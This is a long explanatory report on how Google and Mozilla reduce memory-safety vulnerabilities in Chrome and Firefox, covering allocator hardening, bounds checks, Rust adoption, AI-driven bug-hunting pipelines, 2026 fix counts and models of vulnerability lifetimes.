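PartitionAlloc guards against overflows by placing guard pages, which are stretches of inaccessible memory, at both ends of each region, so a program that writes past the end of a region crashes. Guard pages don't catch an overflow from one block into its neighbour inside the region. PartitionAlloc keeps most of its own records elsewhere, where such an overflow can't corrupt them. It stores the links between free blocks inside the blocks themselves, so it encodes those links in two ways to detect tampering.

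According to LLVM's documentation, *Scudo Hardened Allocator*, Android's Scudo allocator carves small blocks out of shared regions and places guard pages around large ones. Vander Stoep reported that the CrabbyAVIF overflow hit one of these guard pages. The buffer's size mattered because an overflow from a small block could have reached another block first.

Scudo protects small blocks with weaker measures. It randomises their positions and puts a short header with a checksum before each one. The checksum reveals an overflow that has damaged the header, but only when Scudo next reads that header, for example when the program releases the block. Scudo can also quarantine released blocks to hinder use-after-frees, but this option is off by default because it slows the program and increases memory use by a fair amount.

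### Bounds checks for C++

Overflows are easier to stop than use-after-frees, because the program only has to compare a position with a length. C++ programmers often use standard containers, such as `std::vector`, that already store their length but traditionally don't check it on every access. A hardened version of the standard library adds the check. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reported on its use throughout the company's server systems, including Search, Gmail and Maps:

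- The average slowdown was 0.30%.
- The checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs, and Google expected them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year.
- Crashes from invalid memory accesses fell by 30%, because developers fixed the errors that the checks revealed.
- The checks disrupted a simulated attack by Google's own staff and would have prevented an earlier one.

Google got these results from existing code without rewriting it in another language, which makes a strong case for hardening. The slowdown was small partly because the compiler removes unnecessary checks, as it does in Rust. Google also let a handful of speed-critical sections skip the checks after careful review. The rollout still took more than a year, starting with tests that found hundreds of bugs. At Google's scale, even a 0.30% slowdown required substantial extra computing capacity.

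Other software makers can now adopt the same protection more easily. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes how Google rolled it out and worked with Apple on the implementation. Herb Sutter, a longtime leader of the C++ standards committee, notes that the C++26 standard includes a hardened library. The standard also removes the undefined behaviour that came from reading a local variable before it has a value, and programmers need only recompile to benefit.

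The hardened library can't check a bare pointer, because a pointer doesn't record how much memory follows it. Chrome's developers are replacing such pointers with spans, which combine an address with a length:

```cpp
void Draw(int* points, size_t count);    // before: two separate values
void Draw(base::span<int> points);       // after: one value with both
```

In the first version, a caller can pass the wrong count, and nothing checks `points[i]` inside the function. In the second, each access compares `i` with the stored length and stops the program if `i` is too large. Chromium's *The Unsafe Buffers Clang plugin* describes a compiler extension that flags the old style and can turn each use into an error, so developers can't add unchecked accesses to converted code by accident.

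Chromium enabled the warning everywhere but exempted most of the codebase, and developers have been removing the exemptions since. The protected share of the C++ that Chrome ships from Google and closely related projects rose from 65% at the start of 2025 to over 78%, according to *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Jasika Bawa, 2026). By July 2026, 97% of Chrome's first-party code compiled cleanly under the strict warnings. The 97% figure covers a narrower set of code, so part of the apparent jump may come from leaving out the related projects.

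Code can also compile cleanly because a programmer has marked an expression as exempt, with a comment explaining why it is safe, much as a Rust programmer marks an `unsafe` block. Dawn's *Remaining -Wunsafe-buffer-usage Suppressions in Tint* lists some of these exemptions in part of Chrome's graphics code. The developers kept C's unchecked copying function for speed, for instance, but confined it to a single file behind a safer interface. A separate marker lets developers postpone a conversion. Google gives its 97% figure without explaining how it treats code with either kind of marker.

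### Partial coverage and cumulative cost

Chrome's most serious bugs still include the kinds that these measures target. An August 2026 release, described in Google's *Security Fixes and Rewards* (2026), fixed critical use-after-frees in WebGL, Aura and Skia and a critical out-of-bounds write in ANGLE, all components that handle graphics or windows. Google lowers the rating of bugs that MiraclePtr covers, so the critical ratings suggest that MiraclePtr didn't cover these three use-after-frees.

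Three of the four bugs were in graphics code, where hardening arrived late. MiraclePtr works only on memory that PartitionAlloc manages, and Skia began using PartitionAlloc only in early 2026, according to *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026). Google is now extending MiraclePtr and spans to Skia, ANGLE and Dawn, which should shrink these gaps. But the Aura bug was in Chrome's own code, so better coverage of libraries won't be enough.

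Critics of hardening also argue that each protection seems to add little overhead only because its developers test it alone. In *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation*, Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala (2026) combined Checked C, a Microsoft extension that adds bounds-checked pointers to C, with two experimental allocators that prevent use-after-frees. MarkUs searches memory for old pointers before it reuses a block, and FFMalloc never assigns the same address twice. The researchers then compared the hardened C programs with Rust and Go versions of the same nine small tasks, such as generating DNA sequences and simulating the orbits of planets.

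Rust was faster than the hardened C on seven of the nine tasks, and the hardened programs took 1.5 to 4.5 times as long as Rust. The combined tools covered five of the six categories of bug in the study, missing only the use of variables before they have a value. That category accounted for 19 of 12,306 CVEs, so the researchers estimated that the combination could cover 99.8% of them. They based this figure on what each tool should prevent and did not test the individual vulnerabilities.

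Some protections also failed to work together. When the researchers added HWASAN, a tool that tags memory blocks and pointers to detect mismatches, Checked C programs crashed as soon as they tried to reserve memory. This is a smaller problem for finished products, because HWASAN is a debugging tool that its makers don't recommend using in them. Both allocators worked with Checked C, and the combinations still blocked the test exploits.

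Laramore and colleagues measured far larger slowdowns than Google's 0.30%, but they were trying to match nearly all of Rust's protection, using research prototypes on a single laptop. Google added one lightweight kind of check to code that already used standard containers. Laramore and colleagues also left out 14 of the 33 programs, all of which used a common system for parallel work, because they would not compile with Checked C's annotations. The results suggest that software makers can get a useful part of the protection with almost no slowdown, but that approaching Rust's level in C slows programs considerably with current tools.

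### Chrome's move towards Rust

Chrome's security team expects run-time mitigations to reach diminishing returns within the next few years, for two reasons. Run-time checks slow a program more than guarantees the compiler establishes beforehand. Even heavily hardened C++ also still needs a restrictive sandbox, which slows the browser, to comply with Chromium's Rule of Two. Under that rule, code may have at most two of three risky properties: untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privileges.

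The forecast carries some weight because it comes from the team that built MiraclePtr, although the same company has long promoted Rust. It also fits the project's history, since Google first protected the pointers it could protect with little slowdown and now has to accept slower graphics code to protect some of the rest. The existing protections will keep working, however, and the team still calls them its first line of defence and plans to add more.

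Chrome's team is using Rust to replace what it calls "bug nests", code with an unusually high density of past bugs, such as the parsers for JSON, PNG images and web fonts. A Rust parser had fully replaced the old JSON parser by mid-2025 (Bawa, 2025, *Q2 2025 Summary from Chrome Security*). Chrome 139 switched to the Rust PNG decoder, and by the end of the year developers had removed the old C library from the version shipped to users. The eventual goal is to parse all images in memory-safe code (Bawa, 2025, *Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security*).

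These replacements remove the old code's memory-safety bugs, including the undiscovered ones, and make the sandbox less necessary for those tasks. Since 2025, Chrome has also required new outside libraries to be memory-safe or come with a justification.

Rust is also moving into the privileged browser process. In early 2026, developers began testing a Rust version of ChildProcessSecurityPolicy in Canary, Chrome's earliest test version. This component tracks what each renderer may access. Under the Rule of Two, Rust components can handle untrusted data in the browser process without a sandbox, so Google can add features there without the usual slowdown. To make Rust a routine choice, Google is building a central toolkit that gives Rust programmers access to Chromium's basic functions.

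Hardening C++ code may make it easier to move to a memory-safe language. Rust has an equivalent of a span, so C++ code that uses spans can exchange data with Rust more simply. Google has suggested that converting code to use spans could eventually help tools translate C++ into a memory-safe language automatically.

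## The case for finding and fixing bugs at scale

Rewriting or hardening C++ code takes years, and people have to use the existing code in the meantime. A bug fix protects them as soon as they install the update. Bug hunting also works on code in any language and on any kind of mistake. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, explained that Rust was not enough because Mozilla, which helped to build it, can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of C++.

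Before 2026, no defender could search a large program thoroughly enough. Fuzzing was the main automated method. Holley calls it fruitful but says it covers some parts of a browser much better than others. In 2024, Google considered fuzzing insufficient because even heavily fuzzed code still had vulnerabilities. Experts could find many of the remaining bugs by reading the source code, but this was slow and few people could do it. AI models became able to do this within a few months.

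Fuzzing is still useful. Google finds it especially effective at catching bugs that arise when distant parts of Chrome interact, or when a program combines operations that seem unrelated.

### How an AI bug-hunting pipeline works

Language models could suggest possible bugs well before 2026, but too many of the suggestions were wrong. Mozilla tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on high-risk code and got too many false alarms to expand the work, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Open-source projects were also receiving plausible but false AI-written bug reports, which took almost no effort to produce but a long time for maintainers to check.

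The results improved when developers let more capable models test their own suggestions. They did this with a harness, which is software that gives a model instructions and tools, runs what the model writes and returns the results. Mozilla's pipeline works roughly like this:

1. **Pick code.** Staff and automated signals select files or functions to search. Many temporary virtual machines then work in parallel, each on one file.
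2. **Form a hypothesis.** The harness tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug. The model reads the code and looks for a way it could go wrong.
3. **Build a test.** The model writes a test case, such as a web page, that should trigger the bug, and runs it. A sanitizer reports any bad memory access.
4. **Discard the rest.** The pipeline drops suspicions that no test can reproduce.
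5. **Remove duplicates.** The pipeline compares each finding with known bugs.
6. **Fix.** Engineers assess the bug, write and review a patch, test it and ship it.

One Firefox bug involved tables on web pages. The browser stored a layout value in a 16-bit field, which can't hold a number above 65,535, and a table with more rows than that could overflow it. Fuzzers had missed the bug for years. A random generator is unlikely to produce a table that long with the one unusual setting the bug also requires, whereas a reader of the code can see how small the field is and work out what would overflow it.

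Google's pipeline for Chrome separates reading code from running tests. Its search agents examine source code without running it, on locked-down machines with no general internet access. A separate "critic" agent reviews the findings, using files in which Chrome's developers describe which parts of the program should trust each other. Google also gives the models every earlier Chrome CVE and the code's full change history. It repeats the search with several models, because even one model can give different answers on different runs. The triage system then runs any test included with a report on the affected operating systems and browser versions.

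Triage used to take an expert 5 to 30 minutes per report, sometimes longer. Google estimates that automating much of it saves hundreds of hours of developer time a month. By July 2026, models were also writing candidate fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. One agent proposes several fixes, another chooses among them, and others write tests. A developer then reviews the result.

Mozilla describes a more laborious process, in which more than 100 people contributed code in the spring of 2026 and others triaged bugs, tested fixes and managed releases. AI had reduced the work of finding bugs much faster than the work of fixing them.

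### Firefox's 423 fixes in one month

Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes for Firefox in a typical month of 2025. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic sent Mozilla bugs that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and Mozilla fixed 22 of them in Firefox 148. Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing systems. The number of security fixes rose to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March, and reached 423 in April, after Mozilla gained access to a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

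| Source of the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| The same pipeline with other models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| Outside reports | 41 |

The AI pipeline therefore accounted for about 345 fixes, or 82% of the total. The other 78 were still about three times the usual monthly total in 2025. AI may have contributed to some of these too, since outside researchers can use similar tools and Mozilla had seen a significant rise in reports from them.

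It's hard to say how much of the jump came from the better model, because Mozilla was expanding and refining its pipeline at the same time and credits both changes. Once the pipeline existed, switching to a new model took little effort, and Mozilla found that each upgrade improved the search, the tests and the explanations.

Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. A moderate bug would be just as serious but requires unusual and complicated steps from the victim. Low-rated bugs are nuisances, such as a harmless crash. Mozilla rated none of the bugs critical, but it reserves that rating for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to be using, and makes no technical distinction between critical and high.

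Mozilla normally keeps bug reports private for months after a fix, but it published 12 early to support its account. Several describe sandbox escapes, which fuzzers rarely find, and some concern code that was 15 or 20 years old. One report describes a bug that let a compromised process that displays web pages send the privileged parent process any image to decode as wallpaper, exposing the parent to any flaws in the image decoder. The programmers had misjudged which inputs to trust, a mistake that is possible in any language and that Rust's compiler does not check for.

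### Chrome's 1,072 fixes in two versions

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, both from June, compared with 1,036 in the previous 23 versions combined, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). The average rose from 45 fixes per version to 536. By the end of July, Google had fixed over 1,800 Chrome bugs in 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*.

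The 1,072 fixes include bugs from every source. Google attributes the increase to AI, but it has not published a breakdown like Mozilla's. Outside reports were also increasing quickly. By March, Chrome had received more of them than in all of 2025, and Google changed its reward programme to favour reports that add to what its own systems find.

The bug that convinced many of Chrome's security staff was a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years. A compromised renderer could use it to make the browser read files on the user's computer. SecurityWeek attributes the bug to insufficient data validation, so a memory-safe language would not necessarily have prevented it either.

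However, most of the security bugs fixed in Chrome are still memory-safety bugs. *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026) reports 163 memory-corruption bugs and 125 use-after-frees in Chrome 156, which together make up 82% of that version's security fixes. Bug hunters are spending much of their effort on the kind of mistake that Rust was designed to prevent.

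### Scanning changes before release

Searching existing code does not stop developers from adding new bugs, and Google says that bulk scans can't keep up with how fast Chrome changes. It therefore runs two AI tools, Big Sleep and CodeMender, on all proposed changes every 24 hours. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, including at least one that Google considered critical, from reaching users.

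Other models check changes as developers submit them. They suggest replacing raw pointers with spans, flag pointers that may outlive their data, and look for unsafe arithmetic. They also look for harmless code that a small change elsewhere makes dangerous, which ordinary static analysis often misses. Mozilla planned in spring 2026 to scan patches in a similar way, and expected this to work at least as well as searching file by file.

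This scanning considerably strengthens the case for bug hunting, because catching bugs before release lowers the introduction rate, as a safe language does. The guarantee is weaker, though, because a model can miss bugs. Google has not estimated how many vulnerabilities the scanners missed in May, so the 20 it blocked could be most of that month's new vulnerabilities or only a few.

### Delivering fixes before attackers use them

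Each fix also creates a short-term risk. Chromium is open source, so attackers can read a fix as soon as developers add it to the public code, work out what the bug was and attack users who don't have the update yet. Fixes have typically taken weeks to get from the public code to Chrome's stable version. Attackers get more of these opportunities when developers fix hundreds of bugs a month.

Google has responded by moving to a new major version of Chrome every two weeks, with weekly security updates in between, and by July 2026 it was testing two security releases a week. Triage, fixing, testing and release can now take as little as one or two days, so the slowest step may be waiting for the user to restart the browser. Google is working on a way to replace most of Chrome's running processes without a restart. On Macs, Chrome already restarts itself to install an update when it has no windows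 open.

Chrome and its related projects use more than 2,300 pieces of outside code, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form. Many other programs depend on the same components, so a bug in one component may also affect products whose makers have no AI pipeline and release updates rarely. Bug hunting at scale works best for companies that can also update their users' software automatically.

### Fix counts from September to December 2026

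If AI agents were using up Chrome's supply of bugs, the number of fixes should eventually fall. It seemed to fall in September but then rose again. The counts below come from Google's release notes, SecurityWeek, *Google ships fresh Chrome update to fix 247 security flaws* (Cubbins, 2026), and *21 critical vulnerabilities in the latest Chrome update* (Arntz, 2026).

| Chrome release | Date in 2026 | Security fixes | Source |
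|---|---|---|---|
| 149 and 150 together | June | 1,072 | Google |
| Late-July release | July | 370 | SecurityWeek |
| 152 | 25 August | 327 | Google |
| 153 | September | 230 | Google |
| 154 | 22 September | 108 | Google |
| 155 | Early October | 247 | Cubbins |
| 156 | 20 October | 353 | Google |
| 156, later update | 27 October | 52 | Google |
| 158 | 17 November | 204 | Google |
| 158, later update | 1 December | 229 | Arntz |

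Comparing individual versions can be misleading because Google now releases them more often. The 23 versions before Chrome 149 appeared over about two years, or one every four to five weeks. If versions 149 and 150 each covered a similar period, Google was fixing roughly 250 bugs every two weeks. Version 156 and its update contained 405 fixes, and version 158 and its December update contained 433. By this rough comparison, Google was fixing bugs at least as fast in the autumn as in June.

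The bug finders had changed. Xinyang Ge, an Anthropic researcher who often works with Claude, and OpenAI's Codex Security found five of the six critical bugs listed in the October notes for version 156. Google's own agents had been searching the code since early 2026, so the low count in September may partly reflect the limits of those agents rather than how many bugs were left. Some of the later bugs may also have been newly introduced.

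Fix counts also lag behind discovery by varying amounts. On 25 August, Google fixed several critical bugs that its staff had reported in late May, whereas all six critical bugs fixed in version 156 had been reported less than three weeks before. A release with many fixes can therefore include a backlog from months earlier, and a release with few fixes may have few only because developers were busy.

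Mozilla used to group the Firefox bugs it found itself under a few shared CVE numbers. In Firefox 150, three CVE numbers covered 316 internally reported bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally. It has also released new versions more often since September. CVE counts from before and after the change are therefore not comparable.

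Mozilla's new advisories can be compared roughly with its earlier totals of individual bugs. *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports 77 fixes in Firefox 158 in mid-October. *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (Security NEXT, 2026) reports 167 in Firefox 159, which followed on 27 October. The combined 244 fixes are well below April's 423 but about ten times the monthly total of 2025.

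The bugs had not become noticeably less serious. Mozilla rated 108 of the 167 (65%) as high severity, compared with 66% of the 271 that Mythos Preview found in the spring. The two groups are not quite alike, because the later one includes bugs from all sources. But if hunters had already found most of the serious bugs, the high-severity share would probably have dropped.

Newer models also keep finding bugs that Mozilla's searches missed. OpenAI announced in November that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). OpenAI also supplied suggested fixes.

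### Mozilla's claim that the defects are finite

Holley made the most ambitious argument for bug hunting in April 2026, in the week that Firefox 150 came out. Holley wrote that software makers had long accepted that they could not eliminate zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers can use before the maker has a fix) and could only make them too expensive for most attackers. A browser has too much code to defend completely, and an attacker needs only one way in. Holley now thinks defenders can "win, decisively". He argues that the defects are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all".

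His argument depends on the gap between the bugs that machines can find and those that people can find. While it exists, an attacker can pay experts to spend months looking for a single bug that the defender's tools will miss. If machines can find everything the experts can, finding bugs becomes cheap for everyone and the attacker gains much less from the extra spending. Mozilla had seen no category or complexity of vulnerability that human researchers could find but Mythos Preview could not.

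Holley also expects the search to end. He doubts some commentators' prediction that future models will discover new forms of vulnerability that people can't understand, because Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and because people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it. In a footnote, he warns that if AI writes more of the code and makes it too complex for people to understand, bugs could become harder to find at least as fast as the models improve.

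The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. Mozilla has spent years studying the work of leading security researchers, so its judgement that the model matches them is credible. But a model that finds every category of bug that people find may still miss bugs within each category. And once a model has explained a bug and supplied a test, it's easy to believe that an expert would have found it too. The bugs found by a spring 2026 model are also weak evidence of what later models might find.

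Making bugs easier to find helps attackers as well. Defenders have some advantages, because they can scan a change before it is public, and one fix protects every user who installs it. To win in Holley's sense, they would have to find nearly all existing bugs, prevent or catch new ones, and deliver fixes before attackers found the same bugs with similar models. Two weeks later, Mozilla's engineers were more cautious, writing that they had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs but were pleased with their progress.

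### A rated bug and a working attack

Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview found, but they may not all be usable in an attack. Mozilla doesn't usually build an exploit to check. It rates a bug as high severity when a test produces a recognisable symptom, such as a sanitizer reporting a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access, and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort.

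Mozilla's policy is reasonable because proving that a bug is exploitable can take far longer than fixing it, and an engineer who wrongly decides a bug is harmless leaves users exposed. But the policy also means that the 180 high-severity bugs include an unknown number that no attacker could have used.

Because of the sandbox, even an exploitable bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. The sandbox escapes in Mozilla's reports assume that the attacker already controls the sandboxed process, and the model is allowed to alter that process's code to simulate this. Mozilla's reward programme has similar rules for human researchers. These are reasonable tests of the sandbox, but each covers only part of an attack.

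AI is also making it easier to turn bugs into attacks. EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits that give an attacker greater privileges. If each exploit used a different vulnerability, the model exploited 55% of them. That figure doesn't apply to browsers, where an attacker usually has to combine several bugs, but it supports Mozilla's decision to fix bugs without waiting for proof that someone can exploit them.

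### The escape route that Mozilla had already closed

The logs of Mozilla's AI search also contain evidence for changing the design. In JavaScript, objects can take default properties from a shared object called a prototype. Code that alters a prototype can therefore change the behaviour of every object that relies on it, a technique known as prototype pollution. Parts of Firefox's privileged parent process run JavaScript, and in recent years several researchers had used prototype pollution there to escape the sandbox.

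Mozilla froze the prototypes by default instead of fixing each of these bugs separately, so code could no longer alter them. Its engineers later saw in the logs of the AI search that the models had tried this route many times and that the frozen prototypes had stopped them. Seeing this was even more rewarding for the engineers than finding and fixing more bugs.

Vulnerability counts rarely capture this kind of success, because bugs that can't occur don't get CVE numbers. The logs are not a controlled test, since Mozilla does not give the number of attempts and some would have failed anyway. But the models found hundreds of other bugs in the same code and did not get past this change. Bug hunting also contributed to the change, because Mozilla learned from researchers' earlier reports which route to close.

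## Whether old code can be left alone and whether its bugs run out

Google's advice to leave most existing C and C++ in place depends on old code becoming safer over time, and Mozilla's hope of finding every bug in Firefox depends on the bugs eventually running out. Both assumptions are about how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered, which researchers have to infer from the bugs that people find. In 2026, AI agents changed how many bugs people find and where they find them.

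### The half-life of a vulnerability

If people find and fix a constant fraction of a program's remaining vulnerabilities each year, the number left shrinks exponentially. If a vulnerability lasts L years on average, the share remaining after t years is e^(−t/L), where e is about 2.718. The density of vulnerabilities in code of age t is therefore e^(t/L) times lower than when the code was new. Their half-life, the time it takes for half of them to be fixed, is about 0.69 × L years.

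Google applied this formula to five-year-old code. With the lifetimes of about 2.5 years seen in Android and Chromium, the vulnerability density is 7.4 times lower than in new code. With the average lifetime of about 4.1 years found in a study of eleven projects, it is 3.4 times lower.

| Age of the code | Vulnerabilities left if L = 2.5 years | Vulnerabilities left if L = 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|
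| 1 year | 67% | 78% |
| 5 years | 14% | 30% |
| 10 years | 2% | 9% |
| 20 years | 0.03% | 0.8% |

Google simulated a ten-year switch to memory-safe languages in a codebase that doubled in size every six years, with a constant vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years. The switch followed an S-shaped curve, with most of the change in the middle years, so vulnerabilities did not fall exponentially at first. They eventually fell because the unsafe code grew older on average, and the drop in its vulnerability density outweighed the growth in the amount of unsafe code. Google wrote that Android's real results were even better than the simulation's, possibly because Google was also making Android's existing unsafe code safer.

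Bugs in old C code, however, remain until someone finds and fixes them. Google's scenario leaves old code untouched "except for bug fixes", and in practice Google keeps old code in its old language while continuing to hunt for its bugs. If the hunt stopped, the density of bugs would stop falling.

### Vulnerability lifetimes in eleven projects

The 4.1-year average comes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which covers eleven open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. The researchers linked 5,914 CVE numbers to the code changes that fixed them. Projects record the date of a fix but rarely the date of the original mistake, so the researchers estimated when the mistake was made with a tool that shows which earlier change last touched each line. They looked up the lines each fix removed and the lines next to those it added, then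 took a weighted average of the dates.

They checked this method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other researchers and developers had traced by hand. It overestimated the lifetime by 117 days on average. Individual estimates could be wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out, so the researchers relied only on averages of at least 20 vulnerabilities.

| Project | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
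|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump (network analysis) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All vulnerabilities in the eleven projects | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

An exponential curve fitted the combined data well up to about 5,000 days (nearly 14 years), a range that covered 98% of the vulnerabilities. The type of bug made no significant difference to how long it lasted within Linux, Chromium or Firefox, so memory-safety bugs did not seem to disappear any faster than others.

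The average age of the vulnerabilities fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought the more likely explanation was that developers were adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fixed them, because the distribution of ages kept its exponential shape while the code aged. The rise could also mean that developers were adding fewer bugs and working through a backlog of old ones. The researchers were more hopeful about Chromium, where the average age of all code was rising faster than that of vulnerable code, which suggested that some old parts of the browser had matured.

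Estimates of L depend heavily on the method. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, put the median for Firefox at 308 days, less than a third of the figure above. Their estimate is deliberately low because they counted from the first release that contained the newest of the lines the fix changed.

Growth also makes lifetimes look shorter, because a growing codebase always has a lot of young code, where any bugs found are young too. If the number of new vulnerabilities doubled every six years, as the code does in Google's simulation, an observed average lifetime of 2.5 years would mean a true average of about 3.5 years. Five-year-old code would then be about four times safer than new code, rather than 7.4 times.

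### Better searching compared with fewer new bugs

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models the change in the stock of vulnerabilities over time as those introduced, minus those discovered, minus those that disappear undiscovered, for example when developers remove or redesign a component.

Take an invented program that gains 100 vulnerabilities a year and loses them only through discovery. If L is 2.5 years, people find vulnerabilities at a yearly rate of 1/2.5, or 40%, of the stock. The stock therefore settles at 250, where 40% equals the 100 that arrive. Now compare two improvements. Better searching halves L to 1.25 years, or safer coding halves the introductions to 50 a year:

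| Time since the change | Better searching: stock | Better searching: yearly rate of finds | Safer coding: stock | Safer coding: yearly rate of finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 250 | 200 | 250 | 100 |
| 1 year | 181 | 145 | 209 | 84 |
| 2 years | 150 | 120 | 181 | 72 |
| 5 years | 127 | 102 | 142 | 57 |
| Eventually | 125 | 100 | 125 | 50 |

Safer coding and better searching each eventually halve the stock of vulnerabilities, and better searching does it sooner. But with better searching, developers still have to fix 100 vulnerabilities a year, twice as many as with safer coding. The number of finds is a poor measure of progress, because it doubles when the search improves and then returns to its original level, even though the program now contains half as many vulnerabilities. The two improvements together would reduce the stock to about 63.

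Testing before release belongs with safer coding in this example, even when it uses the same tools as a search of old code, because the bugs it catches never add to the number in released code.

This may help to explain why Alexopoulos and colleagues saw neither a rise nor a fall in the average lifetime of Linux's memory-related vulnerabilities after modern fuzzers came into wide use around 2016. They had expected it to rise at first, as very old bugs came to light, and then to fall. The kernel's main fuzzer, syzkaller, had led to more than 3,000 fixes, but most of those bugs never got a CVE number, in some cases because developers fixed them before the next release. New fuzzing methods also kept reaching code that earlier ones had missed. Syzkaller found two of the oldest bugs in the study, each about 13 years old, in USB drivers.

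### The old bugs found in 2026

The AI-driven searches of 2026 found bugs much older than the averages, such as the 13-year-old sandbox escape in Chrome. Mozilla's sample of published reports includes a 15-year-old bug in the code for `<legend>`, the web-page element that labels a group of form fields. Triggering it took a precise combination of unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser. Another bug, 20 years old, was in Firefox's code for XSLT, a language for converting documents. A function could be called again before its first call had finished, and the second call made a table move to a new block of memory and release the old one. The first call still held an address in the old block, which caused a use-after-free.

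A few such bugs are consistent with exponential decay. Firefox vulnerabilities last 3.7 years on average, so about one in 60 would survive for 15 years and one in 230 for 20 years. Firefox has had thousands of vulnerabilities, so some very old ones should remain.

A bug's age is also a poor guide to its importance. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that a 20-year-old bug may be in code that an attacker can't reach. A late public discovery also doesn't prove that the bug was unknown, because government contractors, brokers and private researchers have been searching the same programs for more than two decades.

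A bigger problem for the decay argument is that researchers can measure lifetimes only for bugs that someone has found. If fuzzers and reviewers find the easy bugs within a few years and never find the hard ones, the recorded lifetimes could still follow an exponential curve, and old code would look clean while the hard bugs accumulated in it. Alexopoulos and colleagues considered the related objection that old code seems safe because nobody searches it. They doubted that bug hunters treated old and even older code very differently, and suggested repeating the measurements some years later.

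The Linux kernel now offers a good test, because its developers usually label a fix with the earlier change that it repairs. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, used these labels to calculate how often code of each age needed fixing, with AI models doing the data analysis. The rates had been nearly constant for years. In 2026 they rose sharply for older code. The figures below are for code that was itself written as a fix, and they include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities:

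| Age of the code | Fixes per 1,000 changes per year, 2025 | The same, May–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30–180 days | 69 | 72 |
| 180 days–1 year | 23 | 52 |
| 1–3 years | 9.7 | 31 |
| 3–5 years | 4.8 | 11 |
| 5–11 years | 2.0 | 6.9 |

Other kernel code showed a similar increase. By the third quarter of 2026, all code more than six months old received fixes at 3.9 times the normal rate for its age, or about three times after Beale allowed for more complete labelling. The rate rose most for the oldest code. From April to September, it was 2.5 to 3 times normal for ordinary code one to four years old and roughly 4 to 6 times for code five to ten years old. The median age of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed rose from just over three years to 4.9.

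Code written years ago didn't get worse in 2026, so the increase must come mainly from better or more intensive searching. Beale thinks the evidence that AI is responsible is strong but circumstantial. Contributors declared AI assistance in about 30% of the fixes to older code in the third quarter, and fixes from first-time contributors had risen twelvefold since late 2025.

Fixes to older code surged even in the kernel's core areas, which developers review and fuzz most. They grew 4.5-fold there, compared with 3.4-fold in drivers. Those that mentioned a use-after-free rose from 78 a quarter to 607. The share that received a CVE number rose from 22% to 38%, so the extra fixes were not mostly trivial.

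Even before 2026, the kernel did not quite follow Google's formula. Under exponential decay, the same fraction of the remaining bugs is removed every year. In the kernel, the rate of fixes was roughly inversely proportional to the code's age, so it fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Beale notes that this pattern would arise if some bugs were thousands of times harder to find than others. Old code would then contain mostly hard bugs, which might explain why a better searcher made the most difference there.

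These results support Google's advice about new code better than its advice about old code. In mid-2026, code one to six months old needed fixes about ten times as often as code more than five years old, down from about 35 times as often in 2025, so new code is still the best place to start using a memory-safe language. But old code contained many more bugs than its record suggested, and a simulation with a fixed lifetime can't show what happens when attackers also get better at searching. Old code becomes safer only if defenders find and fix its bugs before attackers use them.

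### Whether the defects are finite

The claim in Mozilla's April 2026 post that "the defects are finite" is reasonable for a single version of Firefox, which has a limited amount of code. But Firefox keeps changing. In Faghani's model, vulnerabilities eventually run out if nobody introduces new ones, but otherwise the pressure can continue indefinitely. In the invented program above, people would keep finding 100 vulnerabilities a year no matter how good the search became.

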